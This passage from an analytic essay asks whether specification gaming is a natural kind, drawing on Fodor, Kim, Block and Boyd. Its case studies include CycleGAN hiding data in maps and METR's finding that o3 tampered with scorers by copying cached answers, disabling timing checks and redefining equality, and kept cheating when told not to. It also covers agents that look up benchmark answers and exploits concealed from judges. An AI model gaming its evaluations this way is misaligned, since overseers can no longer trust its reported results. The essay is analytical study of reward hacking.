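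In these systems, part of the training apparatus does represent the score. The hide-and-seek agents had a second network, the critic, which learned to predict future reward and so determined what counted as "more than expected". But Baker and colleagues used the critic only in training. When the agents played, the policy used the agents' observations and memory, with no information about reward. Neither network received any information about which ways of winning the designers would have considered fair.

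A trained seeker would therefore go on surfing in the same game if the researchers stopped counting points. It is less clear how far the behaviour would extend beyond that game. When OpenAI tested the agents on new tasks, they did somewhat better on many of them than agents trained in other ways. They could place boxes precisely to build a shelter, but they could not use that skill elsewhere after only a little further training.

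### A signal hidden in maps

CycleGAN, a method for translating between two styles of image, developed its exploit without trial and error. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training required each network's output to look like a real image of its type, as judged by other networks called discriminators. It also required a photograph passed through F and then G to come back unchanged. *AI Finds A Way* classes this as supervised learning, although the data did not pair photographs with their correct maps.

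The researchers hoped that F would learn to record the content of a photograph as features of the map. But many different photographs fit the same map, so a translation that recorded only those features couldn't satisfy the second condition perfectly. The trained networks satisfied it anyway, because F had written details of the photograph into the map as tiny variations in brightness that people can't see, and G had learned to read them. In one example, G exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey on the map.

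Chu and colleagues confirmed this by altering the maps. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph nearly as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

The networks improved by gradient descent. The computer calculates how a small change in each of a network's internal weights would alter the loss, a number that measures how far the conditions are from being met, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. This calculation leads towards the exploit, so no lucky variant has to turn up first. Gradient descent also adjusts both networks at once. Chu and colleagues could make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to almost any map, and the pattern needed became fainter as training went on. Training therefore made G steadily more sensitive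 to hidden signals while making F better at producing them, and the exploit exists only when the two networks are used together.

Neither network received the loss as an input or had any information about what the researchers wanted. Yet the behaviour continued after training, as shown by the photograph with the dotted roof, which the networks had never seen.

Treating the symptom of an exploit may not stop it. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports the same problem in networks that edit faces. The researchers randomly flipped, recoloured and shifted the images during training so that a hidden code would no longer survive the round trip, and the networks still hid information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lacked detail. None of these measures removed the cause, which was the requirement to restore the original exactly.

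### Coding agents that tamper with the scorer

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes cases from coding agents. The report uses "reward hacking" for any way in which a model cheats on a task. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and a scorer timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. The code o3 wrote searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that. It also switched off the step that made the timing accurate. On another attempt, o3 redefined the equality test so that every comparison came out true.

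A language model wrote these candidates. Such a model has learned from a vast amount of code how scorers work, so it can write a complete exploit in one go instead of reaching it through small random changes. In this case, its comments described the shortcut. Models may also cheat more when they can see the scorer. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks where the model can see the whole scoring function. METR offers this as one explanation for the difference, but adds that RE-Bench may also be harder or that the software around the model may differ. Its detection methods missed some cases, so both rates may be too low.

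The signal that selects for exploits is harder to identify in coding agents than in evolved programs or reinforcement-learning agents. During a task, a coding agent can carry out a small search by running its program, reading the result and revising, while its files and the session text store what it has done so far. But nothing rewards the model for the outcome. METR notes that its evaluations attach no reward to the scores, and infers that the model learned to cheat during training, on presumably similar tasks, and carried the habit over.

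This inference fits o3's behavior on a task about programming contests, where it often wrote code to read the answers from a file that did not exist. A habit from training would explain this, whereas a model only responding to an opportunity in front of it would have had no reason to do it. But METR did not report on o3's training, and the model could instead be treating the stated score as what its instructions ask for, without ever having been rewarded for cheating. Training language models on exploitable tasks can separate these explanations better than observing a finished model.

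Coding agents differ most from the earlier systems in what they represent. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan to take the scorer's answer fitted the user's intention, and it replied "no" each time. On some other tasks, it reliably replied that its cheating was acceptable. These later answers don't prove that the user's intention affected the model as it wrote the code. The model's step-by-step reasoning is better evidence, and it explicitly discussed the exploit in the flagged runs that METR examined. So in those runs, the model represented the score and ways of raising it while working out its answer.

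When METR added instructions to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its attempts, nearly as often as before. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR acknowledges that these scenarios were somewhat contrived and that o3 might have recognised this.

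Not every case requires this kind of knowledge. In guidance from late 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cheating in an evaluation by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it. Its examples include agents that looked up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent. Other agents, asked to fix a bug, found information about the code's later state in the project's version history. A model could do either while believing it was ordinary research.

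*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, adds a case in which a language model takes part in something close to evolution. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes variations on programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further variations. According to Alex Novikov, one of its developers, the system found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. This closely resembles what o3 did to its scorer, but the exploit arose differently. FunSearch keeps its exploits in a collection of programs, like a genetic algorithm, without any training of the language model. Novikov thought the models of that time were very simple and attributed the system's creativity to the gradual improvement of the programs.

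### Two robots that moved without their feet

*AI Finds A Way* argues that because different optimization methods produce similar exploits, reward hacking cannot be specific to one of them. It supports this with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly written down by the researchers who were there. But the anecdotes are a selection, like Krakovna and colleagues' list, so they can't show how often two methods produce similar exploits. The collection also exaggerates some details. It calls the evolved radio's fitness "near-perfect", whereas Bird and Layzell claim only that such signals gave good scores.

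The collection compares two simulated robots, among other cases. The evolutionary algorithm MAP-Elites found a way for a six-legged robot to move quickly on its back, without its feet touching the ground. Later, a humanoid robot, which the collection presents as a case from reinforcement learning, fell over and moved along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Two unrelated optimizers appear to have found the same exploit.

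The algorithm that trained the humanoid, described in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023), combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. It is one of the quality-diversity methods, which began with evolutionary algorithms such as MAP-Elites. These methods divide the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and look for the best performer in each cell. Batra and colleagues built on an existing quality-diversity method that uses an evolutionary procedure to decide where on the grid to search next, and added reinforcement learning to estimate which changes to the policy would improve speed or alter foot contact. The goal of filling every cell comes from the evolutionary methods.

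That instruction matters because the grid's two axes were the proportions of time that the left and right foot spent on the ground. In one cell, for example, the fastest gait was a kind of jump in which the left foot touched the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. The algorithm also had to find the fastest gait for the corner of the grid where neither foot ever touches the ground, and hip-gliding is a reasonable answer.

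Training trials on this task normally end when the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule to see what would turn up. They told the compilers that they had thought values near zero were unreachable, so the result surprised them. But it satisfied the objective, and their stated purpose was to find diverse gaits across the whole grid. The hip-glide therefore counts as specification gaming only if the target was upright walking, which the height rule normally protects and this experiment had set aside.

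Two other pairs make a better comparison, because in each the behaviour did miss the target and the optimizers differed more. In the first, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move fast, scoring them on horizontal speed, and some became tall rigid towers that scored by falling over. According to *AI Finds A Way*, reinforcement learning produced closely related body shapes in a two-dimensional simulation in 2019. The second pair is FunSearch and METR's o3 case, where both systems interfered with a correct answer that the scorer relied on.

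Even so, a shared exploit may reflect the task more than the optimizers. If a simulator gives credit for falling, any search strong enough to find that flaw will exploit it. To learn whether evolution and reinforcement learning share a tendency to find exploits, researchers would have to run both on the same task, with the same score and a similar amount of computing, and count the exploits each one finds. None of these anecdotes comes from such a test.

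### Which steps the systems share

| | Evolved circuits | Game-playing agents | CycleGAN | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new candidates | Mutation and splicing | Random choice among actions | Gradient steps | Programs written by a trained model |
| Selecting signal | Fitness of the whole circuit | Reward that follows each action | Loss, and how each weight affects it | Training reward (inferred), and test results within a task |
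| What is retained | Genotype | Network weights | Weights of both networks | Weights, and files within a task |
| Score or wishes represented | Neither | Expected reward, in a critic used only for training | Neither | The model can describe both |
| When the score is removed | Continues in the same surroundings | Continues in the same game | Continues on new photographs | Occurs in tests that give no reward |

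In all three kinds of system, some process produces a candidate that scores highly by a route the designer left open. A signal that measures the score, and not whether the candidate does what the designer wanted, then favours that candidate. Some structure stores the result and keeps producing the behaviour even when there is no score. For the coding agents in METR's tests, the selection during training is inferred, so this account applies to them only if that inference is right.

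These shared steps are close to what the word "optimizer" already means, so alone they support few new predictions. It is more informative that exploits tend to return in another form after a repair. This happened in Wilke's self-copying programs, in hide-and-seek and in the face-editing networks, and METR cites a finding by OpenAI that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheat in ways that are harder to detect. But some repairs hold. An agent that Peter Whidden trained to explore Pokémon Red stood watching animated water and flowers because each new frame earned a reward for novelty. When he raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent moved on. Whether a repair holds seems to depend on whether it removes the pressure to exploit or only blocks one route, and that distinction applies to all four systems.

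The systems differ most in how much information about the scoring process the search can use. A genetic algorithm receives a number for each circuit, and the hide-and-seek agents' training receives a number for each moment of play. Gradient descent in CycleGAN also uses the slope of the loss, which it follows back through the discriminators that judge the output. A coding agent may have the scorer's source code and a general understanding of what scorers are for. Hiding that code would make no difference to a genetic algorithm, which never uses it, but might well reduce cheating by coding agents. METR's comparison of its two suites suggests it would, though a proper test would have to compare the same tasks with the scorer hidden and visible.

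## Functional kinds and the problem of multiple realizability

Specification gaming may be a functional kind, whose members share a role but not a mechanism. Money is a similar case, since economists make general claims about it even though it can be a coin, a banknote or an entry in a bank's computer. An evolved circuit and a coding agent may likewise both belong to this kind, even though they reach their exploits by very different steps.

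We could say that a process games a specification if pressure to raise a proxy leads it to produce and keep behaviour that raises the proxy without serving the target. Breeding circuits, reinforcing actions in a game, adjusting a network's weights by gradient descent, and generating code with a language model can all fill this role. Philosophers call a kind with such different realizers multiply realizable.

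Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, credits Hilary Putnam with bringing multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967. Putnam's opponents held that each type of mental state, such as pain, is a type of brain state. He pointed out that they would need to find one physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. Many later philosophers held that the concept of pain is the concept of being in some state with the right causes and effects, whatever that state is made of.

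Jerry Fodor extended the argument to what he called the special sciences, meaning every science other than physics. His example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) argues that each exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics, but that a physical description covering all of them would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". It would be an extraordinary coincidence if that list matched a kind in physics. Gresham's law, if true, holds because of what the exchanges have in common as monetary exchanges.

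For Fodor, the kinds of a science are roughly the categories that appear in its laws. He admits that this is circular, since "law" is no clearer than "kind". But the definition separates monetary exchange from a category such as being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which appears in no scientific law.

Fodor also explains why economists should not split money into its physical forms. If they recognised as many monetary systems as there are materials, they would avoid exceptions to their laws only by having no generalizations left to state. He prefers general laws that sometimes fail. Such a law fails when one realizer of the cause does not lead to any realizer of the effect, and the explanation lies at a lower level. "More training on a proxy produces more exploits" could be a law of this type. The Minecraft agent that did not learn the recipe trick would then be an exception,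 and its earlier imitation of human players might explain why.

Fodor's argument defends the possibility of functional kinds, but not the claim that any particular category is one. He says that a reader who doubts Gresham's law can substitute any true generalization from a future economics. Nobody can do the same for specification gaming, because the dispute is about whether any such generalizations hold for it.

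### Kim's argument from jade

Kim accepts, for the sake of argument, that mental states have many realizers, and argues that this undermines the view that they are kinds. He compares them to jade. People once took jade for a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. "Jade is green" still looks like a law, because it supports predictions about unexamined stones, and we can suppose that millions of green samples agree with it.

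Now suppose someone checks the records and finds that every one of those samples was jadeite. Each sample was still green jade, so it still fits the claim. But we would no longer think the claim well confirmed, because we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and no evidence about nephrite.

The same problem affects any category that joins two unrelated groups. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical example in which records show that ibuprofen helped each of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also has arthritis or lupus. If the records confirmed that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although they contain no information about lupus. Kim considers this way of confirming a claim too easy and illegitimate.

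A category can support generalizations even if it can be described with an "or." Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet African emeralds are still good evidence about the others because the two groups resemble each other in the ways that matter. Jadeite and nephrite may not resemble each other in those ways. Kim cares about molecular structure because it determines how a mineral behaves.

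He then applies this to pain. If pain is the property of being in some state that fills a certain role, and a different state fills that role in humans, in reptiles and in Martians, then being in pain amounts to being in the first state, the second or the third. Calling them all "pain" does not make the three states more alike. Suppose psychologists have firmly established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired. Martians are wired differently, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same of them.

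Kim's second argument for this is that sciences group things by their causal powers, and each case of pain has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it. Otherwise, new powers would appear at the higher level with nothing below to account for them. Pains with causally different realizers therefore belong to different scientific kinds. This leaves a separate theory of pain for each type of creature, along with a shared concept of pain, just as we can keep the word "jade" without expecting a science of jade.

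This argument seems to apply easily to specification gaming. If every coding agent discussed its exploits in its reasoning, as o3 did in METR's flagged runs, we would have many cases of specification gaming in which the system described its exploit. We still wouldn't infer that evolved circuits do the same, because they have no language. Laidlaw and colleagues' tests of a penalty on reinforcement learning may also be no evidence that the penalty would work on a genetic algorithm, though that inference is more tempting. In the same way, a sample made up entirely of jadeite is no evidence about nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

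### What Fodor and Block reply

According to Block, Fodor replies in his later *Special sciences* paper (1997) that jade and pain are different sorts of category. Jade is a closed list, because only the substances that are actually jade could count as jade, whereas pain is open, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if none exists. Block thinks this helps Kim, since an open list is even less likely to support projection than a closed one.

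Specification gaming is open, because its definition also covers optimizers that nobody has built. Forecasters can therefore keep using the term for new systems, but the definition gives them no evidence about those systems. A new type of optimizer could game its objective and have nothing else in common with existing ones.

Fodor's position also leaves unexplained why such different mechanisms should all obey the same higher-level law. While defending himself against Kim, Fodor asked why there is anything except physics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds Fodor's view immensely implausible. Block offers an explanation that Fodor lacked.

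Part of the explanation is what Block calls the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world the laws of nature limit what a thinking thing can be made of and how it can work. The other part is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design push different things towards similar results. Every eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Few materials are transparent enough to do this, so eyes that evolved separately resemble one another in their general principles and, to a lesser degree, in their materials.

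Block therefore distinguishes properties that come from these pressures and limits, which he calls D properties, from properties that are peculiar to one realizer. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt pain again in teeth that dentists had treated without a local anaesthetic, because changes in their sinuses set off traces of the old pain. This is probably a by-product of human wiring, so we should not expect it in creatures whose pain works differently. By contrast, Roger Shepard found that pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code generalize in the same way. The probability that they treat a new stimulus like an old one falls exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in this curve, given simple assumptions about the creature's needs. Block would expect it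 in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

If Block is right, whether something is a kind depends on the property we want to project, and is a matter of degree. Perception, for example, is a good kind for predicting how creatures generalize but a poor one for predicting what a person will feel after losing a hand. Even green jadeite gives us a small reason to expect green nephrite, because there are limits on how a stone can come to look like jade.

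Specification gaming has something close to D properties, since an optimizer is a force that pushes different materials towards the same result. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning both preserve whatever raises a score, so they should share the consequences of preserving it. Block warns, however, that it is easy to invent such consequences. One can argue that evolution must make pain distracting, so that animals attend to injuries, or that it must not, because someone fleeing a bear on a sprained ankle needs to concentrate on escaping. Similarly, one could argue that any optimizer under inspection will learn to hide its exploits, or that inspection may make the honest solution easier to find. Only experiments can tell which happens more often.

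Block accepts that perception is a scientific kind with many realizers, but he doubts that there is a science of all possible perception. A defender of specification gaming as a natural kind needs a version of the first claim, limited to the optimizers that people build or are likely to build. Kim's objection is much stronger against a science of all possible gaming than against this limited claim.

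### Physical systems that forget their details

Physics has well-studied cases of different materials behaving alike. Batterman (2014), in *Reduction and Multiple Realizability*, argues that the usual debate about reduction misses the point of multiple realizability, which he connects with what physicists call universality. The New England Complex Systems Institute's *Universality* describes the standard example. Near a critical point, the density of water turning to vapour and the magnetization of a magnet losing its magnetism vary from place to place in the same way. The two transitions have the same mathematical properties, although water and iron have little in common.

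Physicists explain this with the renormalization group, a method for redescribing a system at larger and larger scales. At each step they average over small regions, which shrinks most differences between the materials but preserves a few features, such as the number of dimensions. Systems that share these features fall into the same class and behave alike. There are several classes, so the method also shows which systems do not behave alike.

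Franklin accepts that the renormalization group best explains universality but argues, against Batterman, that this explanation can be reduced to lower-level physics. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute. If we know why the physical details don't matter, we can project from water to magnets whether or not the explanation can be reduced.

For specification gaming, then, we need to know which details of the optimizer make no difference. Some formal results help. The bound on how badly a simulator can mislead, for instance, holds for every optimizer, but it limits the possible damage and does not predict what usually happens. The evidence about what usually happens is less favourable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the target changed as optimization moved a language model away from its starting behaviour. The results followed one formula under reinforcement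 learning and a different one when the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, so the choice of optimizer mattered even with the same type of proxy and the same task.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro questions whether supposedly different realizers are really different. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), a blog post about his work, describes his example of two kites, one made of paper and the other of nylon. He doubts that this is multiple realization, since both fly in the same way and for the same reasons.

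Shapiro (2000) turned this doubt into a dilemma. If two realizers do their job in causally different ways, they will share few laws beyond the fact that they both do it. If they do it in the same way, any laws they share are unsurprising, but they are not multiple realizers. Either way, Fodor can't have both the rich laws and the truly different realizers he wanted. In a later book on multiple realization, Polger and Shapiro (2016) cast doubt on how general it is in the cognitive sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that attacks on the premise itself have become fashionable.

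Genetic algorithms and game-playing agents seem to fall on the second side of the dilemma. Both try variants, receive a score and favour the variants that scored highly. One stores switch settings and the other stores network weights, but this may matter as little as the difference between paper and nylon. If so, their shared mechanism explains why findings carry over between them, and we don't need a functional kind to explain it.

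Coding agents are harder to place because one system can fall on different sides of the dilemma, depending on which of its properties we ask about. An agent that writes a complete exploit in one go does something no mutation does, so on the first side of the dilemma it would share little more than the definition with an evolved circuit. But the same model's tendency to cheat may come from training that rewarded cheating, and in that respect it resembles the game-playing agents.

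This suggests a way out. Shapiro's test is whether realizers differ in causally relevant ways, and which differences are relevant depends on the generalization. Optimizers that produce candidates in very different ways can all have access to nothing but a score. A law that depends only on this limited access can hold for all of them despite their real differences. We should expect such laws, because selection by a score acts on effects and doesn't remove internal differences that leave the score unchanged.

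### Sorting the generalizations

These arguments give a practical test for any claim about specification gaming. The test is whether the claim should still hold if a different optimizer were used with the same proxy, target and set of reachable policies. If it should, it depends only on the functional role. If it could fail, it depends on the realizer, and evidence from one type of optimizer is weak evidence about another.

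| Generalization | Depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits appear where proxy and target diverge within reach of the search | Role | The search favours whatever raises the proxy |
| After a repair that blocks one exploit, others tend to appear | Role | The pressure on the proxy remains |
| Exploits develop through small steps that each pay off | Realizer | A language model can write a whole exploit at once |
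| Telling the system not to cheat changes how often it cheats | Realizer | Only some systems process instructions |
| Gaming continues when nobody computes the score | Realizer | It depends on what the system stores |
| The system hides its exploit from a judge it has not met before | Realizer | It must be able to work out what the judge will notice |

The claim about reach is the best candidate for a law of the whole category, but it could easily become empty. If "within reach" only means that the search eventually found the exploit, the claim is true by definition. It needs a measure of reach that can be applied before the result is known. Suppose a search draws programs at random and keeps the highest scorer, and one program in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest program. After *n* draws, the chance that the search has found an exploit is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about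 10 per cent after 1,000 draws and 63 per cent after 10,000, whether the programs control a robot or trade shares.

Real optimizers do not draw candidate solutions independently. Layzell's genetic algorithm reached oscillators through circuits that only amplified noise. In Minecraft, training to imitate people apparently kept an agent from finding an exploit. The law can hold for every optimizer, but researchers have to estimate separately which solutions each one can reach, and that estimate will depend on the realizer.

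Block describes a similar debate about rigid objects. Hartry Field offered rigidity as a kind with many realizers, since different forces hold glass and ice together but the same laws of mechanics cover both. Block suggests that Kim could reply that these laws concern ideal rigidity, defined geometrically as all the points of an object staying at constant distances from one another. Glass and ice have this property within limits, and the conditions under which they stop being rigid differ for each material. Likewise, the theorems about proxies hold for any optimizer that meets their assumptions, and the optimizer's mechanism determines whether it meets them and when it stops doing so.

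Concealment has a weak and a strong form, and a claim about it must specify which before anyone can say whether it depends only on the functional role. Wilke's self-copying programs and CycleGAN's maps both hid something without representing an observer. If getting caught lowers the score, any optimizer will tend to keep variants that do not get caught, so this weak form needs only the role. The strong form, adapting to a new inspector on the first meeting, needs much more because the system must predict what the inspector will look for. Evidence of the weak form in evolved programs therefore does not support claims about the strong form in language models.

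METR's instructions not to cheat made little difference to o3, but we can't infer anything from that about a circuit, which can't receive instructions. Exploits also differ in whether they persist. A language model that found an exploit only by revising its program within one task may retain nothing for the next.

### Proxy failure beyond machines

The fullest published case for a kind defined without regard to what its members are made of comes from outside AI. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell et al., 2024) asks whether Goodhart's law, the cobra effect and similar observations are only superficially similar or share a single mechanism. It appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes its main articles with commentaries from other researchers.

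John and colleagues argue for a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure. A regulator, which need not be a person, rewards or selects agents according to an imperfect proxy for its goal. This creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal, because agents gain from anything that raises the proxy. They apply the idea to economics, neuroscience and ecology, with cases ranging from performance targets at work to peahens that choose peacocks by their tails. They add that the failure is often only partial, so a proxy can remain useful while it gets worse.

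One consequence they draw is the "proxy treadmill", in which the regulator changes a failing proxy, the agents adapt to the new one, and the cycle repeats. By the test above, this prediction depends only on the role, and it matches the way some AI exploits returned after repairs. But the article supports its mechanism mainly with illustrative examples, which have the same weakness as the lists of AI exploits.

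*Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* is the commentary that bears most directly on specification gaming. It concerns agents that understand what someone wants and deliberately exploit the wording of the request, as a genie does with a wish. It argues that the proxy failure framework does not cover such intentional misunderstanding and needs to be expanded to include it. Kim would predict this gap, because deliberate misunderstanding requires a realizer that can represent both the request and the wish behind it. The peacock cannot do this, but o3 in METR's tests may be able to, judging by its answers about the user's intention.

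The difference also affects the treadmill. Peacocks adapt to a change in what peahens prefer only over generations, as some leave more young than others, whereas a coding agent can read the revised tests before it writes any code.

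## Homeostatic property clusters and shared sustaining mechanisms

If specification gaming is a functional kind, its members share a role, but that doesn't explain why they would share other properties too. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account of natural kinds that makes this the central question. On his account, a kind consists of a cluster of properties that often occur together and a mechanism that keeps them together. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.

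Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, illustrate the account with dogs. Most dogs have four legs, two eyes and one mouth because they share ancestors, develop in similar ways and live in similar conditions. A dog that loses a leg is still a dog, since no single property is necessary. Boyd also allowed kinds to have borderline members, researchers to add or drop properties as they learn more, and clusters to change over time, as species do when they evolve. He used "mechanism" loosely, to cover both processes underlying the properties and the tendency of some properties to bring about others.

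Specification gaming could therefore be a natural kind even if some cases lacked some of its usual properties. But those properties would have to occur together more often than by chance, and something in the world would have to cause this.

### Disease as a model

The philosopher de Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that if individual diseases are natural kinds, they are homeostatic property clusters in Boyd's sense. The main example is multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that do more damage. Nerve signals then weaken, causing vision loss if the damage is in the optic nerve and bladder problems if it is in the nerves that control the bladder. The damage shows up on scans. Drugs that dampen immune activity help many patients, and disability increases as more myelin disappears.

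One mechanism thus explains the symptoms, the scan results, the response to treatment and the likely course of the disease. Not every patient has every symptom, and doctors don't yet know how the mechanism produces fatigue, which many patients find the most debilitating symptom. According to de Canson, medical researchers who find symptoms that occur together normally assume that some mechanism produces them, and look for it.

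Some medical categories fail this test. "Fever of unknown origin" groups patients who share only a symptom, and de Canson accepts that it does not name a disease. The patients are still ill, but with different conditions. Specification gaming could be a similar category, whose cases share a high score and an outcome that disappoints the designer but have different underlying causes.

De Canson also separates the cause that starts a disease from the mechanism that sustains it. Smoking may lead to lung cancer in one person and heart disease in another, and these are different diseases because different processes sustain them. Likewise, two systems trained on the same faulty score need not end up with the same condition.

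### Which properties go together

The table lists six properties that people associate with specification gaming and shows how well the recorded cases document each one.

| Property | Evolved programs and circuits | Reinforcement-learning agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High proxy, low target | Documented: Sims's falling towers | Documented: the racing boat | Documented: o3's altered timer |
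| Surprise to the designer | Documented: the evolved radio | Documented: the StarCraft retreat | Unclear: METR was looking for cheating |
| Recurrence after patching | Documented: Wilke's self-copying programs | Documented in hide-and-seek, but the Pokémon repair held | Partly: some models switched to cheating that was harder to detect |
| Growth with search power | Not documented | Partly: the target sometimes collapsed late in training | Not documented: no comparison isolates search power |
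| Concealment | Weak form: programs that passed a test by stopping | Weak form: the hand that only seemed to grasp | Partly: cheating that was harder to detect; the strong form is not established |
| Transfer to new tasks | Not documented | Not documented | Inferred: o3 cheated in tests that gave no reward |

Only the first property is well documented for all three types of optimizer, and it is simply the definition of specification gaming. Surprise is also poor evidence of a cluster, because designers usually close the loopholes they foresee, so the exploits that remain are mostly unforeseen. Designed experiments show that gaming can occur without surprise. Osei knew about the rug before training the cleaning robot, and the robot trained only on the sensor still gamed its score.

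Recurrence, growth, concealment and transfer would be more informative, but the evidence for them is patchy and comes from different systems. The radio surprised its designers but was not concealed from them, while Wilke's programs recurred after a repair and were concealed from a test. A property cluster requires several of the properties to occur together in the same cases, which a column that pools different cases can't show. A gap in the table also doesn't mean that a property is absent. Nobody seems to have checked whether an evolved exploit becomes more common with a larger population, although this would be a fairly easy experiment.

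### What would hold the cluster together

Every optimizer applies pressure on its proxy, and that pressure produces legitimate solutions as well as gaming. Under a single scoring rule, Layzell's genetic algorithm produced both real oscillators and the radio. So although this pressure is the obvious candidate for the sustaining mechanism, it can't by itself explain what sets the radio apart. On Boyd's account, it would seem to define a broader kind that includes everything optimization produces, gaming among them.

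One reply draws on disease, since the immune system also protects healthy people, and multiple sclerosis occurs when it damages the body's own myelin. De Canson makes a similar distinction about iron. Slightly low iron often has no symptoms, and de Canson does not count it as a disease because it is a state of affairs, not a process. In iron deficiency anaemia, the shortage causes the body to make less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the lack of oxygen causes breathlessness and fatigue. The disease includes both the shortage and the process it disrupts.

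A hackable proxy is like a mild iron shortage, a condition that may never cause trouble. The mechanism of gaming would combine a gap between proxy and target, a search that can reach the gap, a selection signal that depends only on the proxy, and a store that retains the result. This mechanism is more specific than pressure alone, because honest solutions don't depend on the gap.

This fuller mechanism explains some entries in the table better than others. It explains recurrence if a repair leaves other gaps within reach. It explains growth with search power if a stronger search reaches more gaps, although a stronger search may also find honest solutions that score just as well. It explains weak concealment when detection lowers the score. It does not explain transfer to new tasks, because a store can retain a design that works on only one laboratory bench. To explain transfer, a mechanism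 would have to include how the system generalizes, and an evolved circuit has nothing comparable to what a language model learns from a large body of text.

Response to treatment could be evidence of a shared mechanism, as it is in medicine. If the four-part mechanism is right, weakening any part of it should reduce gaming in every type of optimizer. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, which in effect keeps the search away from distant gaps, worked in five reinforcement-learning environments. A similar test for a genetic algorithm would penalise circuits that behave very differently from a known good one. If that didn't reduce gaming, the shared mechanism could still be real, because the original penalty might work through some detail of reinforcement learning.

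### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

The four-part mechanism is not the only way to draw the boundary. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, the philosopher Craver argues that we can't avoid relying partly on convention when we decide which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism stops and the next starts. This threatens Boyd's account, because the mechanism was supposed to make a kind's boundaries independent of our choices.

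Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, divide the argument into three problems, all of which arise for specification gaming. One is how to draw the boundaries of a mechanism. When o3 took the answer from its scorer, the mechanism might be the reasoning that produced the code. It might also include the training that presumably gave o3 the habit, or the engineers who left the answer where a program could find it. Someone trying to secure a test will focus on where the answer was stored, while someone trying to make the model more honest will focus on its training.

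Another problem is how much detail to include when describing the mechanism. "Selection by a score" covers evolved circuits, hide-and-seek agents and coding agents, while "changing network weights in response to reward" excludes the circuits. Both descriptions are true. Counting mechanisms as different only when their differences have effects does not settle which description to use, because almost any difference has some effect, and we still have to judge which effects are large enough to matter.

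The remaining problem is that causes and clusters don't always match one to one. People can acquire the same HIV infection in different ways, while syphilis can lead to different conditions in different patients. A coding agent might tamper with its tests because training rewarded tampering or because it believed the user had asked for a high score. A doctor treating HIV can largely ignore how the patient acquired it, but someone trying to prevent it cannot. Similarly, an engineer protecting the tests can treat both kinds of tampering as one problem, but an engineer designing the training needs to address each cause separately.

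Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, also describes a regress, taken from Craver. Two liver cells belong to one kind because the same type of mechanism sustains their properties. But a type of mechanism is itself a kind, so we need to know what makes two mechanisms members of it. If the answer is another mechanism, the same question arises again.

De Canson replies that some dependence on our interests is harmless. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, other immune cells repair part of the myelin and symptoms ease for a time, but in the primary-progressive form this repair never happens. Doctors classify these forms as one disease or two depending on their purpose. But they could not classify multiple sclerosis and heart disease as a single disease for any purpose, because no mechanism produces both and nothing else.

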